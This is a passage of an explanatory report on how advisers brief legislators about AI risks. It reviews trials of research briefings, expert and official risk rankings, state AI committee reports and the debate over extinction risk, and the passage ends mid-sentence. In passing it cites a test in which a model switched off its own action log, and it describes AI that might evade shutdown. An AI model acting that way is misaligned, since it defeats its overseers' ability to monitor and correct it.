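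Coders counted a bill as containing research language if it referred to scientific evidence, summarised studies, reported statistical results, cited peer-reviewed work or called for new research. They did not judge whether the evidence was sound, whether the bill represented it fairly or whether the policy would help any children. A bill to fund a useless programme would therefore count if it required an agency to study the results, just as a bill to fund a programme that had succeeded in several trials would. By the same rule, an AI bill that only ordered a study of model testing would score as well as one that drew on years of test results. Researchers who comment on a draft are also likely to suggest adding research language.

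Crowley and Scott defend the measure in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. They report that over 30 years, federal behavioural health bills that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. Juvenile justice bills that named a type of study were 65% more likely to get out of committee. These are correlations, and an experienced sponsor with good committee staff might be better at both citing research and passing bills.

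In the other half of the trial, Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to standard training materials on working with policymakers. In the control group, contact with policymakers and reported knowledge of the lobbying rules both fell significantly. Researchers in the programme kept up their contacts and reported knowing more about the rules. The result is modest, but Congress's shortage of technical advice depends partly on whether scientists stay in contact with policymakers.

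### Fact sheets by email

The collaboration takes a lot of staff time, so some of the same researchers tested a less labor-intensive method during the COVID-19 pandemic. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, known as SCOPE after the method. The researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 state legislators on health committees. Three quarters of them, and their staff, received up to 75 emails between March 2020 and March 2021.

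Each email went out under a researcher's name, with a few lines on why the subject mattered at that moment, a link to a one- or two-page fact sheet, and an offer to answer questions. The team chose subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, such as the pandemic's effects on drug overdoses and child abuse. The control group received no emails.

Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research. Legislators who received the emails produced 24% more posts containing such phrases (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). The absolute effect was small. The researchers estimated 789 additional posts over 16 months, or roughly one for every four treated legislators. About 70% of the legislators in the trial wrote no such posts.

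The emails also changed the language legislators used. Treated legislators wrote 67% more posts with terms from data analysis and 28% more with research-based concepts such as risk factors. They wrote fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. The article's summary gives the drop as 31%, but the rate ratio in its results is 0.31, a drop of 69%. Perhaps offices with plenty of fact sheets felt less need for new studies.

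As in the congressional trial, the measure is a count of words. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misquoted a study to attack face masks would have added to the total. Because the control group received nothing, the trial can't separate the effects of short fact sheets, good timing and the offer of a conversation. Each mailing prompted about two substantial exchanges with a legislator or aide, such as a request for a meeting.

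### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

Adam Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018) came closer to testing an ordinary briefing. In 2015, as a doctoral student, Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans caucus of an unnamed state legislature in the American South. The caucus is a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared briefings on 16 bills then before the legislature and randomly chose four for each of 76 legislators, about three quarters of the lower house. He asked each legislator for a meeting, and all of them accepted.

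For each bill, Zelizer gave legislators a short research report that set out current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped after a set number of course credits. Students training as military officers take extra courses, so they could lose up to two semesters of support. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what interest groups or other politicians wanted.

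Zelizer then found that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of those he had not. The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10). He usually describes it as a 60% increase, which is correct but sounds larger. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he said a meeting on four bills took about 15 minutes and that he gained about one cosponsor for every 20 briefings. At that rate, each extra cosponsor took a little over an hour of conversation, not counting the research.

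The briefings mostly influenced legislators who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by how many of the sponsor's other bills a legislator had cosponsored. The briefing made almost no difference to legislators who had cosponsored few, but among those with average agreement, cosponsorship roughly doubled, from 5.1% to 10.7%. The pattern was weaker, and could have been due to chance, when Zelizer measured agreement only from the previous session. In the published version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), he concluded that information had increased polarisation because it persuaded likely supporters but not likely opponents.

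One bill suggests that the meetings did more than remind busy legislators that the bills existed. It contained an error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and Zelizer's briefing covered the bill critically. The sponsor later corrected the error, and 93% of the legislators who had not received the briefing voted for the bill. Support was 17 points lower among those who had, whereas a mere reminder should have raised it. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single bill that Zelizer singled out after the fact.

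#### Effects on colleagues

Zelizer returned to the same legislature a year later to see whether the information spread. Legislators there shared offices, and their assistants sat together in one room and talked all day. He estimated that a briefing's effect on the legislator's office mate was nearly 80% as large as its effect on the legislator who received it. In the 2022 interview, he put the figure at about 60%. The information spread for bills that reached the floor but not for those that died in committee, as one would expect if legislators look for advice only when they have to vote.

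The political scientist Christian Fong found a similar effect in Congress without an experiment. He looked at members who joined a committee mid-session, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member on the committee's subjects about four more times over the session. An adviser who explains AI testing well to one committee member may also reach several of that member's colleagues.

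In a third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators drew bills at random and discussed them at its meetings. The discussions increased support for those bills. Unlike with private briefings, cosponsorship rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Before a discussion, legislators seemed to mark a bill down because of its sponsor's party, even when they usually agreed with that sponsor. Discussion nearly removed this penalty. Zelizer offers this as a possible explanation and does not claim to have shown it.

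#### The same information from a lobbyist

The 2016 experiment also tested whether it matters who gives the briefing. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, randomly assigned some legislators to a briefing from the caucus staffer and others to one from a citizen advocate, with the same information on the same kinds of bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and interviewed its members on his public access television show. He met 22 of his 24 legislators in person but had no measurable effect on their support. The staffer's briefings appeared to raise support by about 10 points, but two popular bills had been assigned to that group unusually often. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 4 points.

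The comparison between the two men is rough because each group had so few legislators. It is still the best direct evidence that the same facts can have different effects depending on who presents them, and it is consistent with the aides' accounts of judging the person instead of the claim.

Camp and colleagues ran three more experiments in a north-eastern state, each with about 200 legislators. A private college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association for colleges emailed them about student aid and building grants, and asked them to post their support on Twitter. In two of the experiments, every legislator received the request but only some also received a one-page research report. The report made no difference. In the third, the control group received no email, and no legislator in either group posted. Some offices had read the emails, because they replied with thanks and general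 remarks about education.

Lobbying may still be useful despite these failures, because all four experiments took place after the bills or budget items were largely settled, and a lobbyist may have more effect on a first draft. Camp and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, phone calls from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In the other, a lobbyist changed a legislator's public position by taking the legislator's aide to dinner, but not by making the case in the capitol building.

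### Officials outside legislatures

Only one of these trials checked whether a briefing led to a policy being put in place. It was run in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power to act on their own. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with a national association of municipalities and randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors who were due to attend its convention to a 45-minute session. The session covered reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap measure that had increased tax payments in several studies. A local presenter explained the research and handed out a printed summary. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were sending such letters.

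About 32% of the municipalities in the control group were using the policy presented at the session. Attending the session raised the probability that a mayor's municipality used it by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across everyone invited was closer to 4 points. Mayors who could not run again responded as much as those who could, which suggests they were not simply looking for votes.

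Hjort and colleagues concede that the session may have worked by making mayors think about tax, or by telling them that the letters existed. They also say that a plain recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. Vivalt and Coville (2023) mention in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* that mayors also received template letters. With a cheap policy and a letter ready to send, a mayor had very little left to do, and few proposals about frontier AI are as easy to carry out.

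In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, buy the results of a study on early childhood programmes with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36, and they paid more for larger studies. When they learned the result, their expectations moved towards it, although about a quarter did not change their minds.

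#### How much should a study change someone's mind?

Vivalt and Coville examined this question with 162 people at development bank workshops, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. They compared the participants with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In their set-up the rule takes this form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

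Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study's result. Variance measures uncertainty, so an imprecise study should count for less. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points and a study reports 5. If the two variances are equal, k is one half and the new estimate is 4. If the study's variance is nine times as large, k is one tenth and the estimate should rise only to 3.2.

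Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their beliefs more when a study's results were better than they had expected than when they were worse. Together, these two errors could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a programme than the ideal reasoner would, and to make their range of likely effects 31% too narrow. The researchers among them were not significantly better than the officials at revising their beliefs, though the researchers started with lower expectations and less certainty.

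Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news among the Brazilian officials, so that bias may depend on the setting. They calculated that the Brazilians also paid less attention to a study's size than they should have. Vivalt and Coville found that people came closer to the ideal when they saw the number of participants in a study than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. More detail about the spread of results also helped.

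Vivalt and Coville list several other methods that have had some success in improving how officials use evidence, including group deliberation, training in statistics and the decision aids that Toma and Bell tested. Toma and Bell found that US government officials' valuations of a programme responded too little to how much good it did. The aids made a programme's impact easier to judge, for example by presenting two programmes side by side.

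#### Evidence that politicians do not want to believe

All these methods assume that the official wants the right answer. Baekgaard and colleagues tested this in survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted simple evidence. The politicians were less accurate when the evidence clashed with their political views than when it agreed with them. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this, but prior attitudes had more influence when the politicians received more evidence.

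The Brazilian officials showed little sign of interpreting evidence to fit their earlier beliefs. A plausible reason for the difference is that a programme for small children did not divide them along party lines. If that is right, a briefing on an AI risk should work best before the parties have taken sides on it. After that, a longer briefing may only give each side more material to quote in support of its position.

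#### A story or a set of figures

In one of the few trials of policy brief formats, Dodson and colleagues sent different versions of a brief to local officials in the United States. About 59% of respondents gave the ordinary version a high score for strong reasoning, compared with 52% for a version that emphasised risk and 42% for one built around a narrative. The result is a reason for caution about using a story, which guides often recommend. These figures come from *Learning for action in policy implementation*, an editorial that introduces the study alongside others. Only 4.5% of the officials responded, and they may have been more interested in reading briefs than most.

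Emotional language may do better at getting a briefing opened. Scott and colleagues cite earlier email tests in which emotional language and words about threats made legislators more likely to look at research. So did economic figures for the legislator's own state and signs that the research concerned that state or the legislator personally. An adviser on AI who uses a frightening case to win attention could therefore lose some credibility once the briefing is read. No experiment has followed the same readers from opening a briefing to judging its credibility.

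### What the trials tested

None of these trials was about frontier AI. Zelizer's bills dealt with veterans' affairs, a fairly nonpartisan subject, and veterans' groups had no registered lobbyist in that legislature, whereas AI companies lobby heavily. The Brazilian mayors heard about a measure whose benefits several studies had already measured, but much of the concern about loss of control involves events that have not happened. Groups that do brief politicians on AI, such as the campaign organisation ControlAI, have reported on their meetings but have not chosen at random which politicians to meet.

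Most of the trials also tested several features at once. The table separates them as far as the results allow.

| Feature | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Crowley and colleagues and Scott and colleagues matched subjects to offices' current needs | More research language in bills and posts, but neither trial varied timing alone |
| Personal contact | Zelizer briefed legislators one to one | Cosponsorship rose from 8.1% to 13.5%, but he did not compare meetings with paper |
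| The messenger | Camp and colleagues gave a staffer and an advocate the same information | About 4 points more support after the staffer's briefings, none after the advocate's |
| Length | Camp and colleagues added a one-page report to a lobbyist's email | No effect, and no trial here compared short and long versions of the same briefing |
| Local data | Email tests that Scott and colleagues cite | Legislators more likely to look at the research, with no evidence on decisions |
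| A story | Dodson and colleagues compared formats of a policy brief | Fewer officials rated the reasoning as strong (42%, against 59% for the ordinary brief) |
| A clear ask | Hjort and colleagues presented one cheap policy to mayors, and Camp and colleagues emailed requests to post on Twitter | Adoption rose 10 points among mayors who attended, while in the one email test with an uncontacted control group nobody posted |

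## How do advisers choose which AI risks to raise?

An adviser who can raise only one or two AI risks in a meeting chooses them by six main criteria. Four concern the risk itself: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how soon it could happen and how strong the evidence is. The other two are whether the policymaker has the power to act on the risk and whether they have a decision to make soon. A state legislator, for example, can change the criminal law on fake images but cannot control the export of computer chips. A member whose committee votes on an AI bill next week needs to hear about that bill first.

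Risk managers usually start with expected harm, which is the probability of an event times the harm it would do, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 31000, an international standard, advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort accordingly, and that the US government's AI Risk Management Framework tells organisations to triage because their resources are limited. But these guides are for organisations that manage their own risks. A legislator may be unable to do anything about the largest risk, so advisers can't choose what to raise by expected harm alone.

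### Official registers and expert rankings

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It has 95 entries, including pandemics, floods and cyberattacks. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. For likelihood, 1 means below 0.2% and 5 means above 25%. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains that officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for attacks, because malicious threats change faster.

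Officials using this method might exclude human extinction as too extreme. If they included it, its impact score could be no higher than 5, the same as a national power cut.

The register scores sudden emergencies, but the government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes security, the economy or the way people live. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes 26 such risks without giving probabilities, because officials consider probabilistic methods less effective for risks that last for years and affect many systems at once. Its four pages on AI deal mostly with frontier AI. They mention biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, the design of biological weapons and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, but not loss of control.

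The science department does include loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a question in Parliament by the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026). The head of the security service MI5 had also raised the subject in an annual speech on threats in October 2025, while stressing that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". A House of Lords Library briefing for members quotes the speech and describes both the likelihood and the impact of loss of control as uncertain. The AI risks that a British aide lists therefore depend on which official document the aide reads.

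Saeri and colleagues tried to put AI risks on a single scale. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of risk. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five highest averages if nobody took further precautions:

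| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

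An aide could reasonably treat all five as tied, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. A certain, moderate harm can also have the same average as a possible, enormous one. If experts were sure that one risk would cause level 3 harm, and gave another an even chance of level 1 or level 5, both would average 3. But level 3 meant at most 99 casualties and level 5 meant more than a million deaths, so the second risk could have over 5,000 times the expected deaths of the first. An aide who wants to rank risks by expected harm should look at the chance of catastrophe as well as the average.

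These probabilities are probably on the high side. Many of the experts volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), points to a bias in the other direction, because the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research may have made experts more concerned, or those who were already concerned may have been more likely to read it.

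The Delphi panel also estimated the risks if governments and companies took cheap, practical precautions. Its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work or how hard each risk would be to reduce. An aide can learn from their ranking what experts fear, but still has to work out what a member could do about it.

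### Three items and room for one

The member and numbers in this example are invented. An aide has room for one AI item in a briefing and is considering AI-made sexual images of children, incident reporting by frontier developers, and loss of control. Incident reporting is a remedy rather than a risk, so the aide counts the harm it is meant to prevent, which is accidents that happen because a company noticed a dangerous fault and told no one. The aide measures each harm by the number of people seriously hurt over five years.

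| Item | Expected harm | Evidence | What the member can do this session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made sexual images of children | Certain × 20,000 people = 20,000 (second) | Many police cases (first) | Write to an agency about enforcing a law that has already passed (second) |
| Incident reporting | 10% × 100,000 people = 10,000 (third) | A few documented accidents (second) | Vote on a reporting bill in committee next month (first) |
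| Loss of control | 0.1% × 100 million people = 100,000 (first) | Laboratory tests and theoretical arguments (third) | Ask a witness one question (third) |

Each item ranks first on one criterion. Loss of control ranks first on expected harm even at a probability of 1 in 1,000, and would fall behind the images only if the aide put the probability below 1 in 5,000. No one can estimate it that precisely, so the first column depends heavily on a guess. That column also counts the harm to a sexually exploited child and to an adult injured in an accident as equal, which many people would reject.

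The aide could combine the columns by estimating how many people the briefing itself would protect:

people protected = expected harm × share of it that the action would prevent × chance that the briefing brings the action about

Suppose the reporting bill would prevent 20% of the harm from such accidents, and the committee is so evenly split that the briefing has a 10% chance of deciding the vote. That gives 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 200 people. If better enforcement would prevent 10% of the harm from the images, and the briefing has a 1% chance of causing it, that gives 20. For loss of control, the aide guesses 1% and 0.1%, which gives 1. Incident reporting therefore ranks first on this measure, although it ranks last on expected harm. It would stay first even if the aide raised the probability of loss of control from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

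The same bill might also reduce the risk of loss of control by requiring companies to report early signs of it. If it prevented 1% of that harm, the briefing would protect another 100 people. The aide could then use the test in which a model switched off its own log as an example of what a company should report, covering two items in the space of one.

This way of choosing has two problems. Advisers rarely know how likely a briefing is to change anything. Zelizer's finding of about one extra cosponsor for every 20 briefings is one of the few measurements, and gaining a cosponsor is far from passing a law. The method also favours whatever is already on the calendar. If every aide waited for a bill on loss of control before mentioning that risk, members might never learn enough about it to write one.

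An aide can also easily count weak evidence twice, for example by giving loss of control a low probability because the evidence is thin and then marking it down again for thin evidence. Advisers still have a reason to consider evidence separately, because raising a poorly supported risk may hurt their reputation and make it harder to get a hearing for the next one.

### What legislatures select in practice

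State governments in the US have written down which AI risks they consider important. By the time Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, went looking, 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of these had published reports, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. The researchers recorded every risk that each report mentioned, however briefly. They compared the results with 65 research documents in the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using the same 24 categories as the Delphi study. Some of the differences were large:

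| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human interests | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI working less well for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

Migineishvili and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare the counts with those expected if both sets of documents had covered the categories in the same proportions. The difference was statistically significant (χ² = 40.04, p = 0.015). They concluded that the committees had under-represented severe but unlikely scenarios.

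The test is only approximate, because it assumes the counts are independent and a single report could mention many risks. The researchers also used a lenient threshold to identify which categories differed, so a few may have passed by chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for why none of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. If each report had a 48% chance of mentioning it, the probability that none would is less than 1 in 100,000. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks is less certain, since the article gives 16% in its table and 13% in its text, while three of 18 reports would be almost 17%.

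The committees may have had good reasons for their choices. States run schools, police forces and benefit offices, where biased or opaque software can harm residents now, but they have much less power over weapons programmes. The research documents are also an odd comparison, because the repository includes them for their lists of AI risks, while many of the committees were also supposed to promote growth and improve public services.

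Another possible explanation is whom the committees listened to. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Across all 18 reports, the committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks. For example, Migineishvili and colleagues scored the committees' discussion of government services at 30 out of 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks.

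British ministers chose more explicitly which AI risks to focus on. Peter Kyle (2025), then science secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, to reflect its focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

#### Surveys of officials and staff

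The most detailed survey of American officials is now more than three years old. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in 2023. Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050, and 53% expected it to harm American democracy. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the probability of a war between great powers.

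Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The parties had similar views on most of AI's likely effects and disagreed more about policy. This suggests that describing a risk may divide an adviser's audience less than proposing a remedy does. Hatz and colleagues also found that 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. British MPs were no more confident in June 2023, when 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023).

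Newer surveys of Congress provide more information about which bills people expect to pass and who they think should regulate. In April 2026, 43% of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought Congress was likely to pass online protections for children before the session ended, and 11% thought it was likely to pass a federal AI framework. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats about both. An aide who considers what a member can achieve this session would therefore have a reason to choose the images of children over a general AI bill.

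In a survey of congressional aides reported early in 2026, 57% supported a combination of federal and state AI regulation, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), and 37% supported federal regulation alone, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. These answers do not show which AI risks the aides considered most serious.

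### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that advisers do damage by raising extinction at all. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects these critics' arguments from editorials, blogs and interviews. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors wrote that talk of an AI doomsday portrays AI as all-powerful, which encourages investment, feeds a race between nations and weakens the case for regulation. They also complained that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies can use the subject to look responsible while they neglect the harm their products already do, and that politicians can use it to cover up their failures.

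The strongest version of the argument is that time is scarce. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and each one on a hypothetical disaster leaves one fewer for biased software, invasion of privacy or sexual images of real children. People who have suffered these harms can testify, and legislators know roughly how to respond. A House of Lords committee took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

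The philosopher Huw Price makes the best case for the other side in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. NASA broke it in 1986, when managers launched the space shuttle Challenger despite engineers' warnings that cold weather could make its seals fail, and seven people died.

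On this view, someone who wants legislators to consider extinction risk has to show only that it is not negligible, while someone who wants them to dismiss it needs to be extremely confident. Price suggests commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude guide to the confidence needed. Nobody can show that advanced AI is anywhere near that safe.

One objection to Price's rule is that anyone could demand a legislator's attention by inventing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny, and that policymakers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. This is a good reason to keep extinction on an adviser's list, but it does not show that extinction should take the only ten minutes available, because the rule does not account for whether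 the policymaker can do anything about the risk.

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the distraction argument, but because they see little sign that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from present harms. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does. But a few laws on present harms can't show how many there would have been without the debate about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

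#### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly divided 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons, into four groups. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

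The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely. The second experiment offers the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

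This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about legislators, none of whom took part. A survey respondent can give two problems a high score, but a committee chair who schedules one hearing has to leave out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The results may still matter indirectly, since legislators will keep hearing about fraud and job losses if their constituents stay worried about them. A direct test would be to brief randomly chosen legislative offices on extinction risk and then count what they did about other AI problems.

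### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Advisers who raise a risk early have little evidence for it, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened or the technology may have become too widespread to control. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

It is possible to write the choice down. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *q* the probability that waiting would then leave it too late to act, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of precautions. For simplicity, assume that precautions work if they come in time and that waiting reveals whether the danger is real. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting has an expected cost of

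*p* × [*q* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *C*]

In an invented example, precautions cost 1, the harm would be 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the danger is real. Whether to act now or wait then depends on *q*, the chance that waiting would be too late. If *q* is 20%, the expected loss from waiting is about 2, so acting now is better. If *q* is 5%, the expected loss is about 0.5, so waiting is better. Two advisers who agree on how likely the danger is could therefore still give opposite advice.

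Much of the argument over loss of control is about *q*. People who favour waiting expect plenty of chances to step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Others point out that an AI system would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, which is a long way off.

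Swoboda and colleagues accept that such checkpoints exist but doubt that any would work after the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might persuade people to give it what it needed, or anticipate an attempt to switch it off. If they are right, the useful checkpoints come early, when the evidence is weakest.

Acting early has risks too. Legislators might choose the wrong remedy, burden companies for no benefit, or exhaust their colleagues' patience on a danger that never appears. Several of the state committees preferred to wait. Vermont's recommended no new regulation of AI in 2020, and Georgia's suggested in 2024 that the legislature keep monitoring the subject. New Jersey's committee did urge speed, but in adopting AI, which it warned would become harder the longer the state took.

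Some measures make waiting safer. If frontier developers have to report serious incidents, a legislature that postpones stricter rules has a better chance of noticing trouble in time, which lowers *q*. This works only if an official with the expertise to understand the reports reads them and someone has the legal power to act on them.

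## What must survive when a finding is cut to a page or a sentence?

After choosing a risk, an adviser must shorten its description, usually knowing that someone else will shorten it again. In the example of the invented safety report, the legislative assistant who wrote the final sentence had never seen the original page, and so could not restore anything the committee aide had left out. The member could not tell that anything was missing.

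The usual defence is layered writing, which puts the conclusion first, then the reasons, then the evidence, so that a reader who stops early still learns something true. Newspaper reporters call this the inverted pyramid, and the US Army calls it "bottom line up front". After a short abstract, scientists mostly go instead from background to methods to results, and discuss the limits near the end. An aide who stops at page three may know why the question matters and how the researchers recruited people, but not what they found.

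When a conclusion moves to the top, any qualification it needs to be true must move with it. A writer can check this by cutting a draft after the first sentence, then after the first paragraph, and asking each time what a reader would believe. "A new AI model disables the record of its own actions" fails, even if a later paragraph explains the test. A version twice as long passes: "In a test designed to tempt it into misbehaving, a new model switched off its own log in 4 of 100 runs."

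There isn't room for every caveat at the top. A qualification belongs there if leaving it out would change what the reader does. The name of the test can wait until page two, but if the company fixed the fault before releasing the model, the member needs to know that before questioning the company's witness. For most test results, five facts are important enough to keep in even the shortest version:

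- what the researchers measured
- the conditions of the test
- what they compared the result with
- how sure they are
- the date of the models they tested

### A biology trial in four versions

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do well on written tests of biological knowledge, and many specialists worry that they could help an amateur make a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

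Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which the researchers set in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

A difference of one person is weak evidence. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

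Other results hint at a benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it (p = 0.059, testing only for a benefit). People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

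An adviser with room for one paragraph could write:

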